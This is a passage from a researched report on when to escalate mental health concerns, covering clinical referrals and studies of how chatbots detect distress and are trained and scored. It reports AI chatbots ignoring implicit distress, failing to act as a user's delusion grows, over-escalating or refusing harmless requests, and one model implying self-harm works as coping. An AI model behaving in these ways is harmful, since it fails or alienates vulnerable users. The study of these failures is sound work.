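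The researchers did not assign patients at random, so some of this difference may be due to the hospitals or the patients. British researchers have begun to prepare for randomised trials. *SAFETEL* (O'Connor, Smillie and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot of safety planning with telephone follow-up. *Enhanced psychosocial assessment and rapid follow-up care* reports another that added a longer conversation in the emergency department, in which patients told the story of their crisis. These pilots test whether a full trial is feasible and are too small to show whether the care reduces self-harm.

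It isn't clear how much the calls contribute and how much the plan does. The review *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations* concludes that safety plans seem to work better with follow-up than alone. The amount of follow-up also varies, from one contact to 11 in the programmes for young people that *A systematic review of existing brief interventions for youth following suicide attempt* covers. The caller was typically the clinician who had discharged the patient. Callers often asked about suicide again and arranged more help if necessary, so the call gave them a second chance to escalate.

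Caring messages require even less of the recipient. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Jerome Motto began writing to former inpatients who had refused further treatment, expressing concern and asking for nothing in return. *One Size Does Not Fit All* reports that in Motto and Bostrom's randomised trial, patients who got letters over five years had a lower suicide rate than those who got none. Modern versions often use text messages. *Managed care updates of subscriber jail release to prompt community suicide prevention* describes plans to send a message that includes the words "We are here for you if you need anything".

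Later trials have been less impressive. *Suicide Prevention and Follow-Up Services* reviewed 25 studies of letters, calls, visits and other follow-up, and 12 found a significant fall in suicidal behaviour. Some of the trials that didn't may be weak evidence against follow-up. In one trial of postcards, for example, some control patients got the cards by mistake and some patients who should have got them didn't. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* adds that researchers still can't tell which features make one kind of contact work better than another. But the messages are so cheap and harmless that even a small chance of benefit justifies sending them, as long as patients who want treatment are still offered it.

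### Consent and how much to pass on

When asking for the student's consent to a referral, the psychologist could show her the letter. American federal privacy law generally lets clinicians share information for treatment without written permission, which is more freedom than many of them think they have. But it gives extra protection to a therapist's separate notes on what patients say in sessions, and some state laws are stricter.

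The harder problem is usually deciding what the clinic needs to know. To judge the danger, the nurse needs to know about the student's weight loss, fainting and test results. The nurse also needs to know how to reach the student and what she has agreed to, but doesn't need an account of the student's last relationship. If the psychologist sends too little, the student has to tell the whole story again to a stranger, and may leave out the fainting. If the psychologist sends everything, the student may regret having confided in anyone. In an emergency, the crew needs much less history, but it needs to know where she is, what she has taken and whether there is a weapon in the room, even if she doesn't consent to sharing this.

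In a warm handoff, the patient hears what the first helper says and can correct it. California's Medicaid programme requires something similar for people leaving jail or prison. As Children Now describes it, the patient has to be there when the new care manager takes over, and they go through the care plan together. The patient's presence plausibly helps, but the trials of warm handoffs did not test its effect separately.

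### Which features have evidence behind them

There is reasonable evidence that referrals work better when the wait is short and the first step is completed before the person leaves. There is good evidence for structured handoffs inside hospitals, but these came with training and observation, and a template alone may achieve much less. After a suicidal crisis, the evidence is better for a safety plan with follow-up calls than for a leaflet with a phone number, though the best study was not randomised.

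There is a strong rationale for tracking referrals, but surprisingly little evidence. *SPS Referral Process*, from CRICO, the insurer of Harvard's hospitals, describes an expert panel that recommended tracking every referral to its end and named who should be accountable for each part of the process, but these recommendations are advice rather than trial results. In Pennsylvania, the 65% attendance rate was no better than the 60% to 70% that Song and colleagues cite from earlier research, though the office may have been dealing with harder cases. The same office referred other patients to mental health staff within their own primary care practice, and 88% of them attended. These patients were less ill on average, but it probably also helped that they didn't have to go anywhere new.

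Some mental health and addiction services seem mistaken in insisting that patients make the first call themselves. The theory is that calling strengthens their commitment, but the call may well identify the more committed patients without making anyone more committed. In *Are Your Patient Referrals Getting Lost in the Shuffle?*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, a doctor named Roberts objects that one of his patients went three weeks without phoning, even though Roberts had written down the number and the services belonged to the same health system. Song and colleagues cite evidence that patients with depression are more likely to attend when somebody else books the appointment.

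The psychologist can also keep seeing the student until the clinic has started treating her. No trial has tested this either, but it takes only an hour a week, and the psychologist would notice if the student never got to the clinic.

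## How well AI systems judge when to escalate

The anxious student may never tell a psychologist that she keeps skipping meals. She may instead mention it to a chatbot while asking what to cook with pasta and an egg. Whether anyone helps her could then depend on the chatbot connecting this with her comment ten messages earlier about not wanting to see people.

Chatbots respond fairly well when someone states a crisis openly. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, in *Between Help and Harm*, gave five AI models 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets, one at a time, and had another model grade the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). Several models were generally reliable when the crisis was explicit, but all five responded poorly to indirect or ambiguous signs. Peart and colleagues cite a similar result for DeepSeek-R1, which responded appropriately to 96% of explicit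 expressions of suicidal thoughts and 52% of implicit ones.

### Distress mentioned in passing

Those tests used single messages, but people often reveal a problem gradually while talking about something else. In November 2026, Peart and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute reported testing this in more than 7,400 conversations. They wrote a script in which a young person asks a chatbot for help replying to a friend, captioning photos, making a meal, working out a budget and planning a weekend away. Three community mental health support workers from London helped them design remarks, or cues, to add to the script.

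The nine scenarios covered depression, psychosis and domestic abuse, each at low, medium and high strength. Each had five cues, none of which stated a crisis. In the medium depression scenario, for instance, the user doesn't want to see anyone, can't concentrate, keeps skipping meals, isn't enjoying anything and is struggling to sleep. The user mentioned either all five cues in message 21 or one each in messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. The rest of the script stayed the same.

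An AI judge rated each model's reply to the 21st message on a five-level scale: no acknowledgement, sympathy only, a gentle suggestion to get support, a firm instruction to get it, and dealing with the person's safety before the task. Two of the support workers had separately chosen the level they would expect in each scenario, once for cues given together and once for cues spread out. They agreed in 15 of the 18 cases, and the researchers used the lower of their two choices in the other three. A reply met the standard if it was at or above the level set for that case.

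| Model | Met the standard, cues together | Met the standard, cues spread out | At least a gentle suggestion, cues spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

The support workers hardly changed their expectations when the cues were spread out; only one expected a weaker response, and only in one scenario. But all six models responded more weakly, and Grok 4.3 ignored the distress in 57% of conversations, up from 1%.

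For the main experiment, the researchers lightly edited the combined message to make it read naturally. When they repeated the experiment with the cues word for word, the difference shrank for GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 but remained in all six models. An earlier study that Peart and colleagues cite found a similar difference. Three assistants intervened appropriately in 88% of cases when a user's statements about suicide came in a single prompt, and in 50% when the same statements came over five turns.

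It isn't clear why the two Claude models did so much better, but Peart and colleagues suggest that the developers' guidelines may play a part. Anthropic asks Claude to volunteer information that a user would want, while OpenAI, in the December 2025 version of its guidelines, told its models never to override what the user had asked for. The experiment could not test this. The researchers also suspect that developers concentrate on explicit suicidal statements because laws and lawsuits focus on them. That would help explain why four of the models often fell short even when all five cues appeared together.

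### How much the Oxford results show

The researchers ran the models without a system prompt (a company's standing instructions to its chatbot) and with reasoning turned off, so the models answered without first working through the problem. The products people use may have a system prompt, memory and separate safety software, so they could do better or worse.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) scored 125 combinations of model and settings on 200 simulated conversations about mental health. More reasoning did not improve the handling of risk on average, and instructions to act therapeutically made almost no difference, though they helped some weak models considerably. So reasoning might not have helped GPT-5.5 in the Oxford test, but this evidence is indirect because K-Bench's simulated patients talk about their problems, while the Oxford user wants help with something else.

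This difference may also explain why GPT-5.5 scored 3% in the Oxford test but had the highest overall score on K-Bench. Patients in K-Bench can also reveal risks gradually, over as many as 20 turns, so gradual disclosure alone is unlikely to explain the low score. GPT-5.5 may do well when the conversation is about how someone feels and badly when it is about something else, such as pasta, although the two tests also set different standards.

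Another limitation is that the user's messages are scripted, so a model that asks how the user has been sleeping gets the next practical request instead of an answer. The scores also cover only the final reply, so a model that recommended a doctor at message 16 but only planned the weekend in its final reply would fail. The conversations are also short, at 21 messages. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as conversations grew longer, while the October version stayed more stable.

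The test also has no human baseline. The support workers who set the standard knew what the cues were for. Someone helping a friend with a budget might well miss them, just as therapists miss most of the clients who get worse. The 3% therefore compares GPT-5.5 with what experienced people think should happen, which may be well above what they would manage themselves. The drop from 59% to 3% is harder to explain this way, because both figures are GPT-5.5's own results.

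The most important limitation for judging escalation is that the standard was only a minimum. A chatbot that refused to help and told the user to phone a helpline in response to every message would have scored 100%.

The best model, Claude Opus 5, seems to have sometimes overreacted. When the cues came together, it put safety before the task in 92% of conversations. One ninth of all the conversations of this kind used the low-strength depression cues, for which the standard was only a gentle suggestion. The rest made up only 89%, so Opus 5 must also have put safety before the task for some users who had said little more than that they were a bit foggy, not that hungry and not sleeping well. These replies all counted as successes.

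Peart and colleagues also ran 30 or 100 conversations per model with no cues. These could have shown how often each model raises concerns about people who are fine, but the paper doesn't report the results. It recommends that future tests include mild remarks that don't add up to anything worrying. Without such results, we know that Opus 5 misses less than the other models, but not how many unneeded escalations it makes.

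### Recognising a crisis without acting on it

A chatbot can also notice that something is wrong and still fail to do what the person needs. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month. The invented user is tired and stressed at first, and asks whether companies track his data. By the middle of the month, he wonders whether his friends' disagreement proves that someone is manipulating them. By the end, he is certain that nearly everyone is being controlled except himself and the chatbot, which he sees as an ally.

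Four psychology students rated each day's reply on how far it treated the messages as signs of a mental health problem rather than questions about technology. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 never treated them as signs of a problem during the 30 days. As the user got worse, these models offered more emotional support and psychological interpretation but never questioned where the conversation was going. Six other models recognized a possible problem only on day 21 or later, when the user had begun to include the chatbot in his beliefs.

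The two versions of GPT-5.1 began to describe the problem in clinical terms, one on day 7 and the other on day 14, and both did so consistently by the fourth week. They gave the user a lot of reassurance and other advice, but neither ever told him to take a break from talking to it. By then the chatbot was part of his delusion, so continuing to talk with him may have undermined whatever it said about his beliefs. Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly as supportive and still recommended stepping away on 23 of the 30 days.

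Claude Haiku 4.5 made the opposite mistake. On day 3, when the user had reported only a bad night and some worry about being watched through his devices, it described his state in clinical terms and told him to stop using the chatbot. It repeated this advice every day after that. Sterna and colleagues consider this premature because unusual experiences often pass, and someone who has them may first need reassurance and help finding the motivation to see a professional.

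Morrin similarly compares chatbots that abruptly stop talking when a user mentions suicide to a psychotherapist who walks out when the conversation gets tricky. Research links ending therapy prematurely with poorer outcomes, and crisis-line callers often improve during the call. Morrin acknowledges that this evidence doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule is harmful.

The experiment with delusions had one conversation per model, so chance may have affected individual results. The user's messages also followed a script regardless of what the models said, whereas a real user who got good advice on day 7 might have written something different on day 8. Newer models are now available, so the ranking is less useful than the finding that a model can recognize a problem and still not act on it.

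### How an AI judge scores a chatbot

It would be slow and expensive for clinicians to read thousands of conversations every time a company releases a model, so researchers increasingly automate the work. A typical example is VERA-MH, which tests how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Belli, Bentley and colleagues set out its design for Spring Health, an American mental health company, in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025).

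One AI model plays a user, following a clinician-written description of the person's background, level of suicide risk and willingness to talk about that risk. The simulated user talks with the chatbot under test. A second AI model, the judge, then reads the whole conversation and grades the chatbot on whether it noticed possible risk, asked about it directly, guided the person to human help, was supportive and kept to the limits of what an AI should do.

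The reliability of the scores depends on how accurately the judge rates conversations. In an early trial, 15 clinicians rated 75 conversations. The judge gave the same rating as a clinician in 41% to 60% of comparisons, depending on what was being graded, and tended to be more lenient. The developers then revised the scoring guide. Bentley, Belli and colleagues report in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* that six clinicians then rated 90 conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and the judge's agreement with their majority view was 0.81.

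The judge agreed with the clinicians' majority rating more often than the clinicians agreed with each other, partly because of how agreement is calculated. When two clinicians outvote a third, one clinician disagrees with the majority, but a judge that sides with the majority is scored as fully correct. K-Bench shows the same pattern, with 94% agreement between judge and consensus and 89% between clinicians. These figures show that a judge can reproduce the majority's ratings, which is useful, but the majority may be mistaken. The judge also missed some serious failures. It caught between 77% and 85% of the ratings where most clinicians saw a high potential for harm, depending on which AI model did the judging.

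When the clinicians themselves rated GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, they found that the chatbot had missed the risk altogether in only 1.5% of their ratings for noticing risk. But in 53% of their ratings for asking about risk, they judged that the chatbot had potentially harmed the user by not checking whether he or she was suicidal or unsafe. On K-Bench, models similarly averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement but 79.9 for exploring the risk. The chatbots in these tests usually detected risk but often didn't ask about it. This omission matters because a direct question is an easy way to avoid both missed cases and unneeded escalations.

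Simulated users may not behave like real ones. Clinicians rated how realistically the VERA-MH users communicated at an average of 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. Vowels and colleagues found that their simulated patients' language overlapped substantially with the language in 50 real conversations, but none of the real users was at risk, so the comparison can't show whether the simulated suicidal patients are realistic.

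In *How do we understand when AI chatbots fail*, epachesky, a therapist, objects that in such tests one AI talks to another and a third marks the conversation, with very little clinical input. epachesky counts ten clinicians who checked the AI judges for three prominent tests: six for VERA-MH, four for MindEval and none for SIM-VAIL. The count for SIM-VAIL may be too low, because Vowels and colleagues describe its automated scoring as calibrated by clinicians. Clinicians also wrote VERA-MH's simulated users and helped write its scoring guide. But the complaint has some force, because all six clinicians who validated VERA-MH worked for the company that made it, and therapists from other backgrounds might have marked the same conversations differently.

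### When the experts disagree

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) shows how differently clinicians might judge the same chatbot replies. Three psychiatrists practised with a rating scale together for 90 minutes, then rated 360 replies on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and potential harm. The reliability of their ratings still ranged from only 0.09 to 0.30 depending on the quality, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. They disagreed somewhat more about replies on suicide and psychosis than about replies on attention deficit disorder.

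In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their ratings. The first, who gave the highest marks, mainly considered whether a reply could hurt someone. The second wanted replies that would lead people to seek help, and worried about one "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". The third emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, and gave good marks for boundaries only when the chatbot said explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. The first psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4 out of 5 for boundaries, and the third gave 163 of those a 2, so averaging their scores gives a 3 that represents neither opinion.

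Such differences affect how escalation is rated. The first psychiatrist, who did not penalise missed opportunities to engage, would probably be satisfied with a chatbot that adds a helpline number to every sad message, but the second might think it drives people away. Adding more raters would make the average more stable but would not settle which psychiatrist is right.

Clinicians agree much more when the question is specific. The VERA-MH raters answered 30 detailed items, such as whether the chatbot had asked clearly about suicidal thoughts, which is probably one reason they agreed more. The studies also used different statistics, and reliability tends to be low when most replies are of similar quality. In K-Bench, clinicians agreed on 98% of the items about clinical judgement but on only 66% of their ratings of suicide risk severity. Most of the disagreements about severity were between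 neighbouring levels, especially high and imminent, and that distinction decides whether someone needs an ambulance or can be given an appointment.

Clinicians can disagree seriously even when they use a specific scoring guide. The VERA-MH clinicians disagreed about a quarter of the time. In the most common disagreement, one clinician called the chatbot's behaviour best practice while another saw a high potential for harm.

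A score therefore depends partly on who set the standard, and small differences between models mean little. K-Bench's leading configurations are 0.01 points apart overall. Larger differences can be real, but their size can still depend on the standard. Two colleagues at one London service set the Oxford standard, and they expected more than a gentle suggestion in eight of the nine scenarios. The judge counted "if it keeps up, maybe see your GP" as only a gentle suggestion because it is conditional. If other experts had accepted a gentle suggestion in every scenario, then with the cues spread out GPT-5.5 would have scored 71% and Claude Opus 5 99%, reducing the gap between them from 84 points to 28. The two Claude models would still have come first and second, but GPT-5.5 would have moved from joint last to third.

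Jafari and colleagues recommend keeping experts' disagreements in the data instead of averaging them. A test of escalation could do this by reporting how often a model satisfies each expert. Clinics could then interpret the same results differently, depending on whether they want a cautious chatbot or an unobtrusive one.

### Which tests count unneeded escalation

Tests differ even more in how they treat a response that is too strong or too early.

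| Test | Missed or late response | Unneeded or early response |
|---|---|---|
| Peart and colleagues | Failure | Success |
| K-Bench | Lowers the score | Includes conversations without risk, but neither main score is a false-alarm rate |
| VERA-MH | "High potential for harm" | "Suboptimal but low potential for harm" |
| Sterna and colleagues | Described as a harmful pattern | Also described as a harmful pattern |
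| CARE | Counted as late advice or an omission | Counted as premature advice |

VERA-MH's approach is reasonable for suicide risk. It gives a worse grade for missing a suicidal user than for questioning someone who isn't suicidal, which fits the threshold rule's assumption that the first mistake usually does more harm. But the two grades don't establish how many unneeded questions are as bad as one missed case. A developer who wanted only to avoid the worst grade could make a chatbot that asks everyone about suicide.

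CARE, a framework from November 2026, tries to count both advice that comes too early and advice that comes too late. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from the chatbot histories of 22 volunteers and had each one talk with an assistant over 60 sessions. Halfway through, most of the simulated users went through a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety. In some versions, the user brought up the crisis again later and was recovering, stuck or ambivalent about getting better. The researchers then judged whether the assistant's advice came before the user was ready, came too late or lacked something clinicians would expect.

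The assistant's advice suited the user's readiness less well after a crisis than in matched conversations without one, mainly because it came too early. This happened most when the user's recovery had stalled. When the user raised the crisis again, the assistant gave advice too early less often, but too late just as often. It rarely gave plainly bad advice, but it often failed to follow up or plan next steps. The same assistant could therefore push too hard and also leave out necessary help, which a single score from too cautious to too relaxed would not show.

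The study's 14,256 simulations all derive from those 22 people and use one assistant, based on a fairly small model. Advice is also a broader category than escalation. The results don't show how often leading chatbots refer people too early, but the method could be used to find out.

A fair test of over-escalation would need many ordinary conversations, because most people who tell a chatbot that they slept badly are fine. Suppose a model interrupts 2% of harmless conversations. In a test with 40 of them, it would probably interrupt one or none, and the developers might conclude that false alarms are rare, even though the same rate would mean thousands a week in a widely used chatbot.

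Researchers would also have to study how the interruptions affect people. Morrin warns that excessive interruption can seem intrusive and make users disengage, and recommends measuring whether people take up the support a chatbot suggests. Vowels and colleagues acknowledge that K-Bench measures how well a conversation matches the scoring guide, and that only studies of real services can show whether users later seek help or get better.

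## Teaching an AI system when to escalate

Long before chatbots existed, computer scientists worked out when a machine should pass a decision to a human, a choice they call deferral. Applying their theory requires a good estimate of how likely the machine is to be wrong, and records of what the right answer turned out to be. Both are scarce when a chatbot has to decide whether to tell an anxious student to see a doctor. Companies therefore train their models largely on people's opinions of which replies are good, so whether a model escalates depends on which mistakes those people penalise.

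### Chow's rule

Chow's rule dates from 1970. It concerns a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories and may decline to sort some of them. A wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and declining costs c, which might stand for a clinician's time. The classifier should decline whenever its expected loss from answering is at least c, which is the general form in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025). If p is the probability that a person needs help, the rule becomes:

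- answer "no" if p is below c;
- decline if p is between c and 1 − c;
- answer "yes" if p is above 1 − c.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for declining to answer is 0.2, compared with 1 for a wrong answer. The classifier then answers only when it is more than 80% sure. It would answer at either 88% or 96%, so a system can learn to follow the rule without estimating every probability exactly.

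This version treats both mistakes as equally bad, but the same reasoning works when one is worse than the other. Suppose we assign a loss of 50 to a missed case, 1 to an unneeded escalation and 0.5 to a clinician's review. The system should carry on when p is below 1%, escalate without a review when p is above 50%, and ask the clinician when p is in between.

The rule can fail badly if the probabilities are wrong. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, warns against using it with inexact confidence scores estimated from data, which are the only kind most real systems have. If a detector estimates that 0.5% of a group of users need help when 5% do, the system will escalate none of their cases to a clinician.

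### When the human would do worse

Chow's rule also charges the same price for every deferral, as if the human were equally good at every kind of case. Learning to defer drops this assumption. The system estimates how well the human would do as well as how well it would do itself. Let y be the right answer, m the machine's answer, h the human's answer and β the fee for asking. The loss on a single case is

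- 1 if m ≠ y and 0 otherwise, when the machine decides;
- β, plus 1 if h ≠ y, when the machine defers.

The machine should therefore defer when

P(human wrong) + β < P(machine wrong),

where both probabilities are for cases like the one at hand. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) extends this to several experts, each with a separate fee, and the best choice is whichever has the lowest expected cost. In the invented examples below, β is 0.05.

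| Case | Machine wrong | Human wrong | Expected loss if the machine defers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ambiguous joke about dying | 30% | 10% | 0.15 | Defer |
| A slow decline in weekly symptom scores | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | Let the machine decide |
| A remark that depends on local customs | 15% | 5% | 0.10 | Defer |

With c = 0.2, Chow's rule makes the right choice only for the joke. It hands the symptom scores to the human because the machine's confidence is low, even though the human would do worse. It also leaves the remark about customs with the machine, whose confidence is fairly high, when the human would do better. The symptom scores are a realistic example, since in the Hannan study a formula spotted deteriorating clients far better than the therapists did. A clinic might do better still by showing the clinician the machine's estimate.

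Researchers usually can't train a system on this loss directly, because it jumps between values and standard training methods need a loss that changes smoothly, so they use a smooth substitute. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proposes one that treats "ask the human" as one more possible answer. In each training case, it rewards the system for giving the right answer and also for asking if the human got that case right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the system learns to ask when the human is more likely to be right. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) credits Mozannar and Sontag with the first substitute for this problem that has this guarantee.

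Much of the later theory concerns stronger guarantees and larger numbers of experts. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) also covers systems in which the predictor is already trained and only the decision to defer must be learned. This case is more useful for language models because clinics will not train their own from scratch.

All these methods need past cases with a record of both the human's answer and the right one. A hospital that uses AI to read scans can sometimes get the right answer from a biopsy. A company whose chatbot talks with a lonely student usually has neither a clinician's judgement of the conversation nor a record of what happened to her afterwards.

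### Rewards for abstaining and asking

Language models write open-ended replies, so their developers teach them in a different way. In reinforcement learning, a model writes a reply, a person or another program scores it, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scoring decides how readily the model admits ignorance. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. A model that is right with probability p gains on average by answering when

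p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k / (1 + k).

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the model should always guess. If the penalty k is 4, it should answer only when it is more than 80% sure, as in Chow's rule with c = 0.2.

Recent models still differ in how often they abstain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Claude Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error. Whether this is progress depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

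The model can also ask the user a question, which is often better than guessing or calling in a human. Asking is harder to reward because its value appears only later in the conversation. A grader who sees a single reply may prefer one full of advice to one that asks "Are you thinking about suicide?", even if the right response depends on the answer. Graders therefore need to score whole conversations. Anthropic does this in some of its tests, partly to check whether Claude asks clarifying questions. Its reviewers found Mythos 5.1 more likely than Mythos 5 to ask directly about suicidal thoughts.

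### Sword Health's safety layer

Developers can also leave the language model as it is and build the escalation decision around it. In July 2026, Areias and colleagues reported a test of a system of this kind from Sword Health, a digital health company. The system has three parts:

1. A small classifier reads each new message together with the whole conversation so far, and labels it safe, a risk of self-harm or a risk of harm to others. The developers tuned it to miss as little as possible.
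2. A reasoning model checks each flagged message against a written policy. It dismisses figures of speech, academic discussion and accounts of past events with no sign of present danger.
3. If the reasoning model confirms the risk, the system gives the chatbot a protocol before it replies. For self-harm, the chatbot should acknowledge what the person said, state its concern openly, recommend a crisis service if the danger is imminent, and carry on the conversation afterwards.

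If a user writes "this deadline is killing me", the classifier may flag it, but the reasoning model should dismiss the flag. If the user has written goodbye letters, the reasoning model should confirm the risk. When the signs are ambiguous, the chatbot should ask for clarification before escalating.

The reasoning check resembles a clinician's follow-up question, except that it uses only what the person has already said. On one set of single messages, it cut false alarms from 10% to 1.6%, while sensitivity fell by only about one percentage point. On a set of Reddit posts about mental health, it cut false alarms only from 7.5% to 5.9%.

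For the main test, a language model played 200 invented patients, based on real online accounts, in conversations with GPT-5-chat and the open-source Qwen3.5-27B. Five psychologists rated the conversations without knowing whether the safety layer was on. The safety layer detected risk with a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.85. The table gives the estimated probability of each rating for the chatbots' responses to risk.

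| Rating | Qwen3.5-27B alone | With safety layer | GPT-5-chat alone | With safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper escalation | 28.3% | 87.5% | 62.9% | 88.5% |
| Under-escalation | 63.9% | 4.3% | 31.5% | 6.2% |
| No escalation | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Over-escalation | 6.5% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 5.2% |

The two models performed almost identically with the layer despite performing very differently without it, which suggests that most of the judgement came from the protocol. This is encouraging for clinics that can't afford to train a model.

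Over-escalation hardly changed, but the psychologists rated escalation only in conversations where they had found a risk. The layer raised an alarm in 15% of the safe conversations, and the table has no data on how the chatbots treated those users. Even for the risky conversations, the estimates are imprecise. The range for over-escalation by Qwen with the layer is 1.2% to 28.3%.

All the false alarms in safe conversations were about harm to others. When the system reported a risk of self-harm, it was always right. That is a very good result, but the test had only a few hundred conversations without self-harm, so the true false-alarm rate for self-harm could still be around 1%, which would be 10,000 people among a million users.

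The comparison also somewhat overstates the layer's benefit. Each pair of conversations was identical until the system first confirmed a risk, when the researchers switched the layer off in one copy. The results therefore mainly show how much the protocol helps once the system has detected a problem. The layer caught only 57% of the individual messages that at least one psychologist considered risky. It usually detected a risk in the conversation eventually, but a real user might have left by then.

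Nine of the paper's ten authors work for Sword Health, and the tenth has received a fee from it as a scientific adviser. Areias and colleagues acknowledge that simulated patients are likely to be more coherent than real people in a crisis. The system needs a test with real users, preferably run by independent researchers.

### How OpenAI trains ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes how the company wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, had outside experts review its definitions, trained GPT-5 further and then measured the change. In the months before the update, more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped by writing ideal replies, rating the replies of different models and advising on the approach.

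| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in undesired replies in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as clinicians rated them | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated test score, before and after | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

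These are OpenAI's own estimates, and the company warns that they may change as its methods improve. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February, so 0.15% of them would be about 1.35 million people.

The clinicians' ratings are probably the best evidence of improvement. OpenAI used the same guides to train and grade the model, so a high automated score partly shows that the model had learned the guides. The clinicians found a smaller improvement, but they compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two rows compare it with an earlier GPT-5.

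The automated scores are also a poor measure of over-escalation. According to a technical addendum from OpenAI, the main measure checks only whether a reply contains something its policies forbid. A chatbot that gave a helpline number to everyone who mentioned a bad day would apparently pass. When it measures how common crises are, OpenAI does acknowledge the trade-off, and accepts some false positives to find more of the real cases.

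OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further round of training in May on risk that builds gradually. OpenAI also trained a separate model to write "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT can use for a limited time if a serious concern arises. In long conversations, safe replies improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

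This work focused on acute danger, which may be why GPT-5.5 still did so badly in the Oxford test, where the user only skipped meals, slept poorly and avoided friends.

OpenAI also checked for overreaction by asking users to compare ordinary chats with and without the summaries, and they had no meaningful preference. The check is useful, but an average preference could easily hide a bad experience for one user in a thousand.

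### How Anthropic trains Claude

The approach Anthropic described in December 2025 includes reinforcement learning. The company defines an appropriate reply using people's preferences and data it generates from its own view of Claude's ideal character. In-house experts advise on sensitive conversations, and Anthropic passes advice from ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, to its training team. When Anthropic finds a problem in testing, it can change the reward model, the program that scores replies during training.

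Anthropic's tests cover overreaction more than OpenAI's main measure does. They include harmless requests about suicide, such as questions about prevention research, to see whether Claude refuses them. In longer conversations, they check whether Claude offers resources "without being overbearing".

Claude's good behaviour still depends heavily on the system prompt in Anthropic's own app. In the September tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in 60% without the prompt and 94% with it. Reviewers had noticed that the model sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, so Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt before launch, which partly fixed the problem. Anthropic also relied largely on the prompt in June, when Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide.

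Adding an instruction takes far less time than retraining and seems to do little harm. Fable 5.1 refused 0.45% of harmless requests about suicide with the prompt and none without it. But other companies that build products on Claude don't automatically get Anthropic's prompt. A start-up that doesn't write a good one may give its users something much closer to the 60% version.

### Learning how cases turned out

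Clinicians also learn from rules and from other people's opinions, but good clinical training adds feedback on what happened to the patient. A junior doctor who sends someone home may find out the next morning that the person came back in an ambulance. Psychotherapists get less of this feedback. The experienced therapists in the Hannan study identified none of the clients who deteriorated, so years of practice without feedback seem to be a poor way to learn to recognize deterioration. Outcome monitoring gives therapists some of the missing feedback.

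Chatbots usually get even less feedback. If the student closes the app after the chatbot suggests a doctor, the company's records don't show whether she made an appointment, took offence or collapsed. Its graders can judge whether the suggestion was sensible, but not whether it helped.

Knowing the outcome would not be enough to tell whether escalation helped. If the student sees a doctor and recovers, she might have recovered anyway. A randomised trial could test this, but the worst outcomes are rare. Even among users of mental health services in England, a trial would need about a million people in each group for a year to have a good chance of detecting a one-fifth fall in suicides.

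More common outcomes would be easier to study. A chatbot could ask the student a few days later whether she had seen the doctor and whether the suggestion had been welcome. Many people wouldn't answer, and those who did might not be typical, but the developer would still learn more than from a rating of the reply alone. A company can carry sensitive information from one conversation to another for a limited time, as ChatGPT's safety summaries already do. But OpenAI designed those summaries to recognise danger, not to find out whether earlier advice had worked.

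### Practising on borderline cases

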